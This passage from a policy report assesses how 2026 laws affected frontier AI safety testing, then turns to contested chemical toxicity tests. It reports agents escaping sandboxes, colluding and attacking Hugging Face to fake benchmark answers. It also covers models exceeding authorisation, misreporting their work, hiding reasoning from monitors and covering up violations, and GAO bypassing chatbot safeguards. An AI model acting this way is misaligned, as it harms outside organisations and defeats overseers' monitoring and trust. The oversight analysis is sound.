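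| Anthropic | A separate compliance framework; low-refusal models in tests of AI research | An uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.7; a commitment to list capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | Security-audit commitments, now in the compliance framework |
| Google DeepMind | Thresholds for manipulation and misalignment; harder cyber tests | The figure "2x" in its threshold for faster AI research | Details of elicitation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are in the report on Gemini 3 Pro |

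The cyber tests improved most clearly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists Google's tests as existing capture-the-flag puzzles and eight challenges that measured four skills. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google used 50 challenges on those skills and a new set that simulates complete multistage attacks. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated networks and had it look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software.

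OpenAI also gave clearer reasons for its biology decision. It treated GPT-5.5 as "High" capability but below "Critical", partly because the model fell short of numerical thresholds OpenAI had set in advance. On two of the tests, it compared the model with groups of 12 and 19 people with doctorates. This partly answers the complaint about unexplained conclusions, but readers still have to trust that OpenAI set the thresholds at the right level.

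For AI research, by contrast, Anthropic ran six sets of tasks on Opus 4.7 but did not use them to decide whether the model had crossed its threshold. It relied instead on whether the model's capabilities showed a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and on a senior officer's judgement of whether the model could replace research staff. The officer drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. This may well be better evidence than a benchmark that has become too easy for the model, but an outsider would find it much harder to check.

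The most worrying loss is in uplift trials, as the institute found none for any of the nine flagship models. Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which experts with doctorates worked out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. OpenAI has mentioned no controlled trial since GPT-5's system card. Google cited preliminary results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other older models.

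Anthropic had a plausible reason to skip an uplift trial for Opus 4.7, because it judged the model less capable than Claude Mythos Preview. Later in 2026, it again had teams of people work with a model in the exercise that informed its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2. But because a developer can drop uplift studies and still comply with the Code, the duties did little to keep developers running the tests that most closely resemble real misuse.

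### More detail on elicitation, less on uncertainty

Developers now say more about how they try to bring out a model's abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table, OpenAI said it used low-refusal versions of GPT-5 "where relevant" but didn't specify the tests. For GPT-5.5, it specified that outside researchers got such versions for cyber and biology tests. Anthropic reported using them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by Opus 4.7 it also reported using them in tests of AI research.

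A longer list of techniques doesn't show that the effort was sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50% on this point. The company's framework listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but lacked the comparison the Code calls for between these techniques and what a likely attacker would try.

There is less evidence that developers' use of statistics improved. They already reported numbers of attempts in 2025, such as 50 per task in some of Google's tests for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI let GPT-5.5 try each simulated network 16 times and each problem in CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, three times. If a model fails every attempt at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 17% after 16 attempts, or 63% after three, at 95% confidence.

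The institute has no indicator for confidence intervals or other measures of uncertainty, so its index cannot show whether developers report them more often. STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria, is a better tool. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to developers' chemical and biological benchmark results. If researchers scored the 2026 reports the same way, they could properly compare reporting before and after the duties applied, but only for benchmarks, because this version of STREAM leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies.

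### Outside testers and the days before release

By mid-2026, OpenAI used the widest range of outside testers. Apollo Research, SecureBio, the cybersecurity company Irregular, and the American and British government institutes tested GPT-5.5 or early versions of it. Google named three private testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The index lists only the UK AI Security Institute for Opus 4.7.

OpenAI and Google told the Future of Life Institute that their longest continuous access for an outside tester was between two and three weeks. That is less than the Code's 20 business days. It is longer than the week or less that testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the companies are different, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend.

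Some outsiders can publish their own findings. SecureBio has published results for pre-release versions of a model, corrected for questions that models refused to answer. The correction matters because two older models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two test sets. OpenAI says testers need its approval to publish details from pre-release testing, but can publish freely if they repeat their tests on the released model.

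OpenAI said that outside testers finished evaluating GPT-5.5 only after it had deployed the model broadly to its own staff. But Meta said that outside testing of its Muse Spark model finished before broad internal use.

The last stage before release is still poorly documented. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same versions they had put through their final safety evaluations. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round and described the changes. But the institute's risk tables don't record how many days passed between the last test and the release, so readers can't tell from them whether the duties gave evaluators more time to react to a bad result.

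### Frameworks gained promises and lost precision

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the material changes other than new commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google's framework once defined a threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The newer version refers only to "historical rates", which leaves Google more room to decide when a model has crossed the threshold.

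The 75% figure makes the revisions look worse than the full count does, because companies also added 173 commitments. If additions and strengthened commitments count as gains, Zhu's figures give this comparison:

| Date of the new version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened or added |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January 2026 | 113 | 84 |
| From 1 January 2026 | 117 | 166 |
| From 1 January 2026, without Meta | 106 | 96 |

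Developers together added more commitments than they dropped after California's law took effect, but only because Meta added 57 in one revision. The count also gives trivial and important commitments the same weight, so a developer that dropped a numerical threshold and added two promises to hold meetings would show a net gain.

Zhu's data don't show that California's penalties for broken commitments encouraged companies to promise less. Weakened, removed and moved commitments made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before the law took effect and 72% afterwards. But companies may have cut promises in anticipation of the law, and there are too few revisions to rule this out.

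Readers often can't identify these changes from company announcements. For 64% of material changes, the company's account did not identify what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if the account only has to mention the general type of commitment. On the stricter measure, the share was 60% for the three revisions before 2026 that came with an account and 67% for the five later ones. So few revisions are weak evidence of a trend, but the new duties clearly didn't solve the problem.

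xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. One of them, between December 2025 and June 2026, contained 44 material changes. California requires a justification within 30 days of a "material modification", but the statute doesn't define that term, so Zhu's count doesn't settle whether xAI broke the law.

A Claude model did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Other Claude models agreed closely with the final coding on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether the company had announced it. The finding that existing commitments mostly weakened is therefore better supported than the exact share of unannounced changes.

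### Signing the Code explains little

If the Code changed what developers report, reporting should have improved more among its signatories than among other companies. The institute's two tables of elicitation practice allow a rough check.

| Developer | Code's safety chapter | Reported elicitation, November 2025 | Reported elicitation, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Detailed (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Detailed (Claude Opus 4.7) |
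| OpenAI | Signed | Detailed, with gaps (GPT-5) | Detailed (GPT-5.5) |
| Google | Signed | Detailed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Detailed, mostly in an earlier model's report (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | Signed | None found (Grok 4) | Use of models without safeguards (Grok 4.1) |
| Mistral AI | Signed | Not in the table | None found (Mistral Large 3) |
| Meta | Refused | None found (Llama 4) | Detailed (Muse Spark) |
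| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | None found (R1) | None found (V4) |
| Alibaba | Not a signatory | None found (Qwen3-Max) | None found (Qwen 3.5 Max) |

Meta, which refused to sign the Code, improved the most. Its report on Muse Spark described tests that used repeated attempts, tools, ways to manage long tasks, and versions of the model that refuse fewer requests. The report devoted more than 50 pages to chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks. Mistral AI signed the whole Code, but the institute found no public account of dangerous-capability tests for Mistral Large 3.

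This doesn't show that the Code failed. Mistral's silence could be lawful, since the Code doesn't require signatories to publish their full reports. Meta also faces legal pressure, since Article 55 applies to it and California's law very probably does too. Meta's experts also had more to test, since they could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack.

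Companies also chose whether to sign the Code. A developer that already ran the tests had less to lose by promising to run them, so the signatories would probably have looked better even if the Code had changed nothing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched existing company practices to the Code's measures in July 2025, before the duties began. The November table is also an imperfect baseline, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the month the EU's duties started.

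Safety documentation seems to depend a good deal on the habits of individual companies. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) studied the documents that accompany downloadable models. Their use of safety terms depended more on who had developed the model than on its popularity or technical features. Many safety sections warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the model was tested.

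### What caused the changes?

The law's influence is clearest in the new compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices align with the Code and California's law. The framework lists all four risks that the Code requires developers to consider, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked only biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic issued its compliance framework in December 2025, weeks before California's law took effect, and Zhu found that the framework's section on updates follows the statute almost word for word. Voluntary commitments, competition and better models don't explain why these documents appeared when they did or why they use the law's categories.

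It is much less clear whether the law also led to new tests. Harmful manipulation is the best case to examine, because the Code requires developers to consider it and few companies' frameworks covered it. In METR's December 2025 comparison, only Google's and Nvidia's frameworks listed manipulation as a risk.

To test Gemini 3.1 Pro for manipulation, Google simulated conversations and ran a study with human participants. The model was more effective at changing people's beliefs than a comparison without AI, but no more effective than Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could run campaigns to suppress votes or divide a country's population, even though its framework set no threshold for manipulation. These tests fit the Code well. But Google's tests drew on 2024 research into manipulation, and OpenAI, which had signed the Code, mentioned no manipulation tests in its system card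 for GPT-5.5.

Earlier voluntary commitments explain much of the rest. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before EU enforcement began, presents safety tests, system cards and outside red-teaming as the company's practice "for years". It doesn't name any test that OpenAI added because of the Code. OpenAI has an interest in appearing to have been responsible all along, but its earlier system cards support the claim.

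Voluntary commitments are a less convincing explanation for improvements in 2026, when companies were also weakening some of those commitments. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened promises to pause development. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

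Rising capability probably explains most of the new cyber tests. Anthropic began looking for other measures because its latest models had solved nearly all its capture-the-flag puzzles, and GPT-5.5 had also reached the top of OpenAI's professional-level set. A developer in that position would need harder tests even without a law, at least to know what its product could do. Rising capability doesn't explain the loss of uplift trials, since these are more informative with a stronger model.

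Competition could explain that loss, because trials with people take weeks and rivals release models quickly. It could also encourage better reports, since customers may prefer a company that seems careful. One of the institute's reviewers suspected "safety-washing", in which companies advertise small differences in safety while sharing the same large risks. None of these sources separates the effect of competition from the effects of cost and staff priorities.

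The attack on Hugging Face and the summer's other disclosures came after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, so incidents can't explain much of what it recorded. Later changes are harder to attribute, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers within weeks of those disclosures. A developer that tightened its tests in the autumn of 2026 could have been responding to its own agents' behaviour, to the Commission, or to both.

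The effect of a legal duty may be easier to isolate in Illinois. SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. As of June 2026, none of the nine companies had reported an independent review of its own safety evaluations for its flagship model, so there was little existing practice that could be mistaken for the law's effect. That baseline is already changing. An outside assessment of Anthropic's biological risk decision for Mythos 5.1 has since appeared, and the White House accord calls for its signatories to hire auditors by the end of 2026.

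### What the confidential reports leave unknown

OpenAI may have tested GPT-5.5 for manipulation and reported the results only to the AI Office. It may instead have relied on written analysis, or done very little. The public evidence fits all three possibilities because only the AI Office sees the full model report. Outsiders could therefore miss an improvement that the law caused, or assume that one happened privately when it did not.

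The gap extends beyond test results. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that model reports must describe how a model should behave, which requests it should refuse, and its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. GovAI argues that developers should supply the prompts for each of their own products that uses the model. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic publishes both its system prompts and a description of intended behaviour. If another company's model starts refusing fewer dangerous requests, a researcher may be unable to tell whether the company intended the change.

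Anthropic's compliance framework lists the changes across four versions up to July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the first three from its website, so readers can't check the list against the earlier texts.

Leading developers show little sign of having stripped the detail from their public system cards now that a regulator receives fuller reports. The cards for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still contained enough detail for the institute's staff to list individual tests and numbers of attempts. But only the AI Office could compare these cards with the confidential reports. It could publish how many model reports included a manipulation test, an uplift study or confidence intervals, without naming a developer or revealing a test question. It also receives every update to a signatory's framework within five business days, so it could already check whether each company's list of changes is complete,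 as Zhu points out.

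## Have required assessments changed decisions, and what did they miss?

At least three times in 2026, a developer restricted or withheld a frontier model after its own tests gave worrying results. Each time it gave up sales or time, which is stronger evidence that testing affects conduct than a longer system card would be. But the developers attributed these decisions to their own policies and judgement, not to any law.

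### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available and to use it in a defensive cybersecurity programme instead. In the system card, Anthropic gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the card, reports that the model passed every task in Cybench, a set of security exercises, and scored 0.83 on the CyberGym benchmark.

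A perfect score shows that the test is too easy for the model, but not how well the model would do against a defended system. Some evidence suggests the concern was justified. A US official told the Associated Press anonymously that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a test exercise, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

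Anthropic had tested the model under both its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, and the separate framework it wrote for its legal duties. But the card states that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains two readings of that sentence. One is that the policy failed to stop a release that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous. The other is that Anthropic was worried about a specific threat rather than the general danger that the policy addresses. Either way, Anthropic could apparently have released the model without breaking its policy. The decision is therefore good evidence that test results matter to Anthropic's managers, but it does little to show that written rules matter to them.

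Another post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that Anthropic missed its policy's deadline for explaining how a significantly more capable model changed its risk assessment. If that is right, Anthropic was late with a required explanation that would have taken little effort, although it took a burdensome step that its policy didn't require.

The restriction lasted about two months for models of this class. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It offered the same model without those safeguards to a few trusted partners, under the name Mythos 5.

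### OpenAI calls Astra "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention
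- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when it has only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

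Of the three decisions, this one has the clearest link between a result and a rule. OpenAI had published a threshold, and its evidence was that Astra had succeeded, so the evaluators did not need to find the upper limit of what Astra could do. The framework then required safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI seems to have applied its rule cautiously, since a browser and an operating system may not amount to the "many" critical systems in the threshold.

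The burden of the designation is harder to isolate because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks over an attack by its agents on another company in July, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. The lasting limits on customers were narrow. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber features at first, but paying customers were due to get Astra within days of its 3 September launch, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

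OpenAI's judgement that these safeguards were good enough for release is more open to dispute than the designation. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also set traps using the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents had been working on in July. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to get into the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

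A trap built from one incident can show that a developer has fixed that behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model will ignore other limits. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a statement to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on LessWrong, rejects drawing broad conclusions about alignment from scores on everyday tasks.

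### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that this was because the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model was more likely to exceed what users had authorised and less accurate in reporting what it had done. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

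The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI has difficulty making an agent persistent while keeping it within its permissions. OpenAI therefore gave up an improvement that customers would probably have wanted, which makes a purely commercial explanation less convincing.

OpenAI says the test results led directly to the decision, but outsiders can't check this because the reports identify neither the two evaluations nor the passing score. The Preparedness Framework doesn't help much, because deception and exceeding permissions are not among the risks it tracks. The timing also complicates OpenAI's account. Three days before the news broke, OpenAI had disclosed that another of its agents had escaped its network restrictions, so the managers were deciding under unusual public scrutiny. OpenAI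 has since produced GPT-6.2 Astra, so it lost one version of the product, not the whole line.

### Decisions in the other direction

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy six weeks before it restricted Mythos Preview. In the old version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary, the new version also puts less weight on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall risk assessments, which Anthropic must publish regularly.

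There is a reasonable case for moving away from thresholds, because developers can rarely prove that a model is below one, and an overall assessment can include evidence that a single test leaves out. A developer that pauses alone may also just let a less careful rival take the lead. But a rival's progress has no bearing on whether Anthropic's own model is safe. The new policy makes the consequence of a bad result depend on the competition, whereas the old pledge specified it in advance.

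The rewrite also shows a weakness in laws that hold developers to their own frameworks. A company can remove a burdensome promise before a test result triggers it, as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

In August, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly disagreed about whether to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a pause days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue. The companies had different models and safeguards, so they could both have been right, but there was no common standard a regulator could have used to check.

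Developers also avoided costly decisions by judging that a model had not crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but placed it below CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Developers also judged Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2, and GPT-5.6 Sol to be below "Critical" for AI self-improvement, after contested or inconclusive tests.

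These conclusions may all be correct. But OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the higher level, without waiting for proof. If developers applied that standard to every danger, they would find it much harder to conclude that a model had not crossed CB-2. They would also restrict some harmless models, which is presumably why they don't apply the standard that widely.

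Developers rely on safeguards when they accept that a model is capable, and government auditors have now tested some of these safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) released in November 2026, found that GAO investigators could bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtain information that could help someone plan an attack. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results did not support comparisons between the four systems.

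### What earlier assessments had said

The summer's incidents test the assessments more harshly, because models actually did some of what evaluators had been trying to predict. In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym when agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

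Agents also got into an application on another cloud platform and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In separate incidents, an OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system's database, and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

Evaluators had seen much of this behaviour before, on a smaller scale. *Overview* reports that Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview recorded earlier versions of the model escaping from test environments, stealing credentials and covering up rule violations. According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published before the attack, found that agents could secretly start limited "rogue deployments" and exploit gaps in monitoring, but that these deployments would not survive a thorough investigation. Sol had also cheated unusually often in METR's tests in June.

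Anthropic had described a related danger in its risk report on Mythos Preview, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to exploit or tamper with "that organization's systems or decision-making". This description fits what OpenAI's agents did to OpenAI quite well, but it does not cover the harm to an unconnected company.

The assessments seem to have missed the scale of the July incident. Evaluators usually ask what one model can do on one task, but the agents in that incident came from separate tests, pooled their discoveries and divided up the work. Even specialists didn't expect this. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot".

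The legal duties were also poorly suited to the model that led the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The EU's Code ties the deadline for a model report to the date a model goes on the market. California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are more relevant, but they would not have helped with a risk that nobody had recognised.

### What the investigators found

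In August, OpenAI published its own findings, and METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, published an independent report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, which is far more than most outside evaluators get. But OpenAI limited their inquiry to 7–13 July. This excluded the warning signs in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which lasted until 19 July.

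The outside investigators' work still changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), names the search for solutions online as a primary driver. The investigators found that agents had worked out a way to fake an answer to any task within four hours. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make the faked answers look legitimate. Protecting the answers better would therefore not have removed their main motive.

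The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent got its answer. ExploitGym was supposed to measure skill at exploiting software, but it would have credited agents that faked the result. A regulator who saw only a high score from these runs could not have known whether the agents had exploited the software or faked the result.

OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. It later found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its public product. This creates a difficulty for the Code, which asks developers to give evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards and plenty of computing power. Those conditions make a low score more informative but also make the test more dangerous,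 and the agents that drove the attack were using exceptionally high reasoning effort. Developers therefore need stronger containment for thorough tests than for superficial ones.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that models were escaping from test environments. An internal team noticed some of the activity in late May. When a security team dealt with a related fault in early July, its leaders did not know how significant the May activity was, and testing resumed.

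OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence about how the monitors would perform in the next incident. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so it was partly testing them on a case it already knew the answer to.

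### Repairs and another escape

| Failure in July | What OpenAI says it changed |
|---|---|
| Agents in isolated tests could reach each other and the internet through a shared internal service | Stronger separation, so that one compromised system should not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks |
| Nothing monitored the models' reasoning in these evaluations | Monitoring is now compulsory when models at least as capable as Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning |
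| Staff did not pass on early warnings effectively | Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run; for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
| Agents persisted with tasks that may have had no solution | Training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for help or stopping |
| Agents took instructions from one another | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions |

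OpenAI also began to require models of Astra's class to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them internally. This matters for developers' legal duties because it moves a test-based decision from public release to a much earlier stage.

The new controls were soon tested on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, Mint reports, whereas in July OpenAI had not known for about a week that its agents had breached Hugging Face. But staff took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI had set a 30-minute standard for the most severe alerts and may not have classed this one among them, but an agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. The company then paused training, evaluation and other work with tools for its most capable models.

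The repairs also depend on models revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that in adversarial tests it could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to. Astra otherwise broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol, but OpenAI was relying more on monitoring written reasoning while its models were becoming harder to monitor.

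Officials had mostly responded with questions. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. The European Commission sent its own questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Such inquiries can establish what happened, and an incident-reporting deadline can make a developer disclose what it knows. Neither would have warned Hugging Face earlier, because Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A duty to monitor dangerous tests while they run would have addressed that delay more directly, and a regulator could enforce it without deciding whether the tests were valid.

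## How did chemical regulation work with contested toxicity tests?

Toxicologists have argued for decades about whether the standard tests for dangerous chemicals give repeatable results and predict harm to people. Regulators required the tests anyway and used them to set warning labels, exposure limits and bans. Some tests improved under this legal requirement, while others stayed in use long after their faults were known.

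### Four tests and the arguments over them

**The lethal-dose test**, or LD50, estimates the dose that kills half of a group of animals. John Trevan, a British pharmacologist, introduced it in 1927 to standardise the strength of drugs, and regulators later adopted it to rank poisons. In the traditional test, laboratory staff force-fed a chemical to between 40 and 200 animals.

The result is a single number that looks precise but can change a lot when somebody repeats the test. *Variability of LD50 Values from Rat Oral Acute Toxicity Studies* reports that results for some chemicals fell into at least three of the four hazard categories used by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A chemical's hazard label could therefore depend on which study a company submitted. The test also covers only rapid poisoning, so a chemical that causes cancer after 20 years can get a reassuring result.

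**The rabbit eye test** dates from 1944, when John Draize and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described it. *In Vivo Reference Data Used for an Assessment of Test Method Accuracy* (2006), a US government review, explains the procedure. Staff put 0.1 mL of a liquid into one eye of an albino rabbit, leave the other eye untreated, and score the injuries over a period that now lasts up to 21 days. In Draize's scheme, they multiplied a score for the cloudiness of the cornea (up to 4) by a score for the area affected (up to 4) and then by 5. A cornea translucent over its whole surface scored 2 × 4 × 5 = 40, while one completely opaque over a small area scored 4 × 1 × 5 = 20. There is no biological basis for treating the first injury as twice as bad. Most regulators have since dropped the weighting, but the underlying scores still depend on the observer's judgement.

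Weil and Scala's large collaborative study, *Study of intra- and interlaboratory variability* (1971), examined how much the results of the eye test and a similar skin test varied within and between laboratories. It became a standard example of how hard it is to get consistent results from rabbits.

Much better figures came 45 years later, when Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction*, used software to extract results from the files that companies had submitted to the European Chemicals Agency. They examined 491 substances that had at least two eye tests with a clear result. When one test found no irritation, another agreed 94% of the time. When one test found severe damage, another agreed about 73% of the time and found no irritation in about 10% of cases. After a mild or moderate result, the most likely outcome of another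 test was no irritation.

The 94% is less impressive than it looks because about three quarters of the substances weren't irritants, so even a mediocre test would often have given two negative results in a row. The software also couldn't identify a clear category for most of the substances with repeated studies. But the finding about mild irritants is hard to dismiss, since 77 of the 86 substances with at least one "mild" result also had a "non-irritant" result.

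There is even less evidence on whether rabbits predict injuries in people. Haseman, Choksi and colleagues (2005) looked for data to assess this for severe injuries and found none (*Analysis of the Estimated Underclassification and Overclassification Likelihoods*). Older studies show that people and rabbits often react alike to mild and moderate irritants. But a 1% solution of one detergent blurred people's vision, although detergents of that type generally didn't damage rabbits' eyes even at higher concentrations. Some soaps showed the opposite pattern.

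The rodent cancer study exposes rats and mice to a chemical for about two years, most of their natural lives. *Historical perspective of the cancer bioassay* (2005) reports that a study costs $1 million to $3 million, takes three to six years to complete, and uses 50 or more animals in each group.

Even 50 animals are too few to detect a small risk directly. If a chemical caused cancer in one animal in 1,000, a group of 50 would show no extra tumours about 95% of the time. Toxicologists therefore use doses far above what people normally encounter, and then have to estimate the effects of low doses. A high dose may injure tissue in ways a low dose would not, so a chemical that causes tumours in rats may not cause cancer in people at normal exposures.

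Repeat tests of the same chemical also often disagree. *Data quality in predictive toxicology* (Gottmann, Kramer and colleagues, 2001) compared 121 pairs of cancer studies, each pairing a US government study of a chemical with one from the scientific literature. The two studies agreed on whether the chemical caused cancer in 57% of cases. If about half of tested chemicals come out positive, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Differences in study design may explain some of the disagreement, but accounting for species, sex, strain and target organ didn't improve the figure much.

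**The Ames test**, which the biochemist Bruce Ames developed in the early 1970s, uses *Salmonella* bacteria that can't make histidine, a nutrient they need. Testers expose the bacteria to a chemical, often with liver extract to imitate how the body metabolizes the chemical, and count the colonies that grow without added histidine. More colonies than usual mean the chemical is causing mutations, which can cause cancer. The test takes days. *Alternatives to Animal Use in Testing*, a chapter of a 1986 report for the US Congress, says that changes in bacteria's simple genetic material are relatively easy to detect.

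The Ames test is much more repeatable than the rabbit eye test, but it measures mutation in bacteria, not cancer in people. Asbestos, for example, causes cancer in people but tests negative. Early studies suggested that the test detected about 90% of carcinogens. In the 1980s, researchers in the US government's testing programme found that it detected fewer than half of the chemicals that had caused cancer in their rodent studies. Because the rodent studies are also unreliable, nobody could tell exactly how many of the misses were errors in the Ames test.

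### Acting on a result that might not repeat

Regulators dealt with the rabbits' inconsistency partly by deciding in advance what a mixed result would mean, but US agencies chose different rules. For household products, a company tests six rabbits. If four or more react, the product is an irritant, and if none or one reacts, it isn't. If two or three react, the company tests a second group of six. Three or more reactions in that group make the product an irritant, and no reactions clear it. If one or two react, the company tests a third group, and a single reaction there makes the product an irritant. The EPA instead classifies a chemical by the worst-affected rabbit out of three or more.

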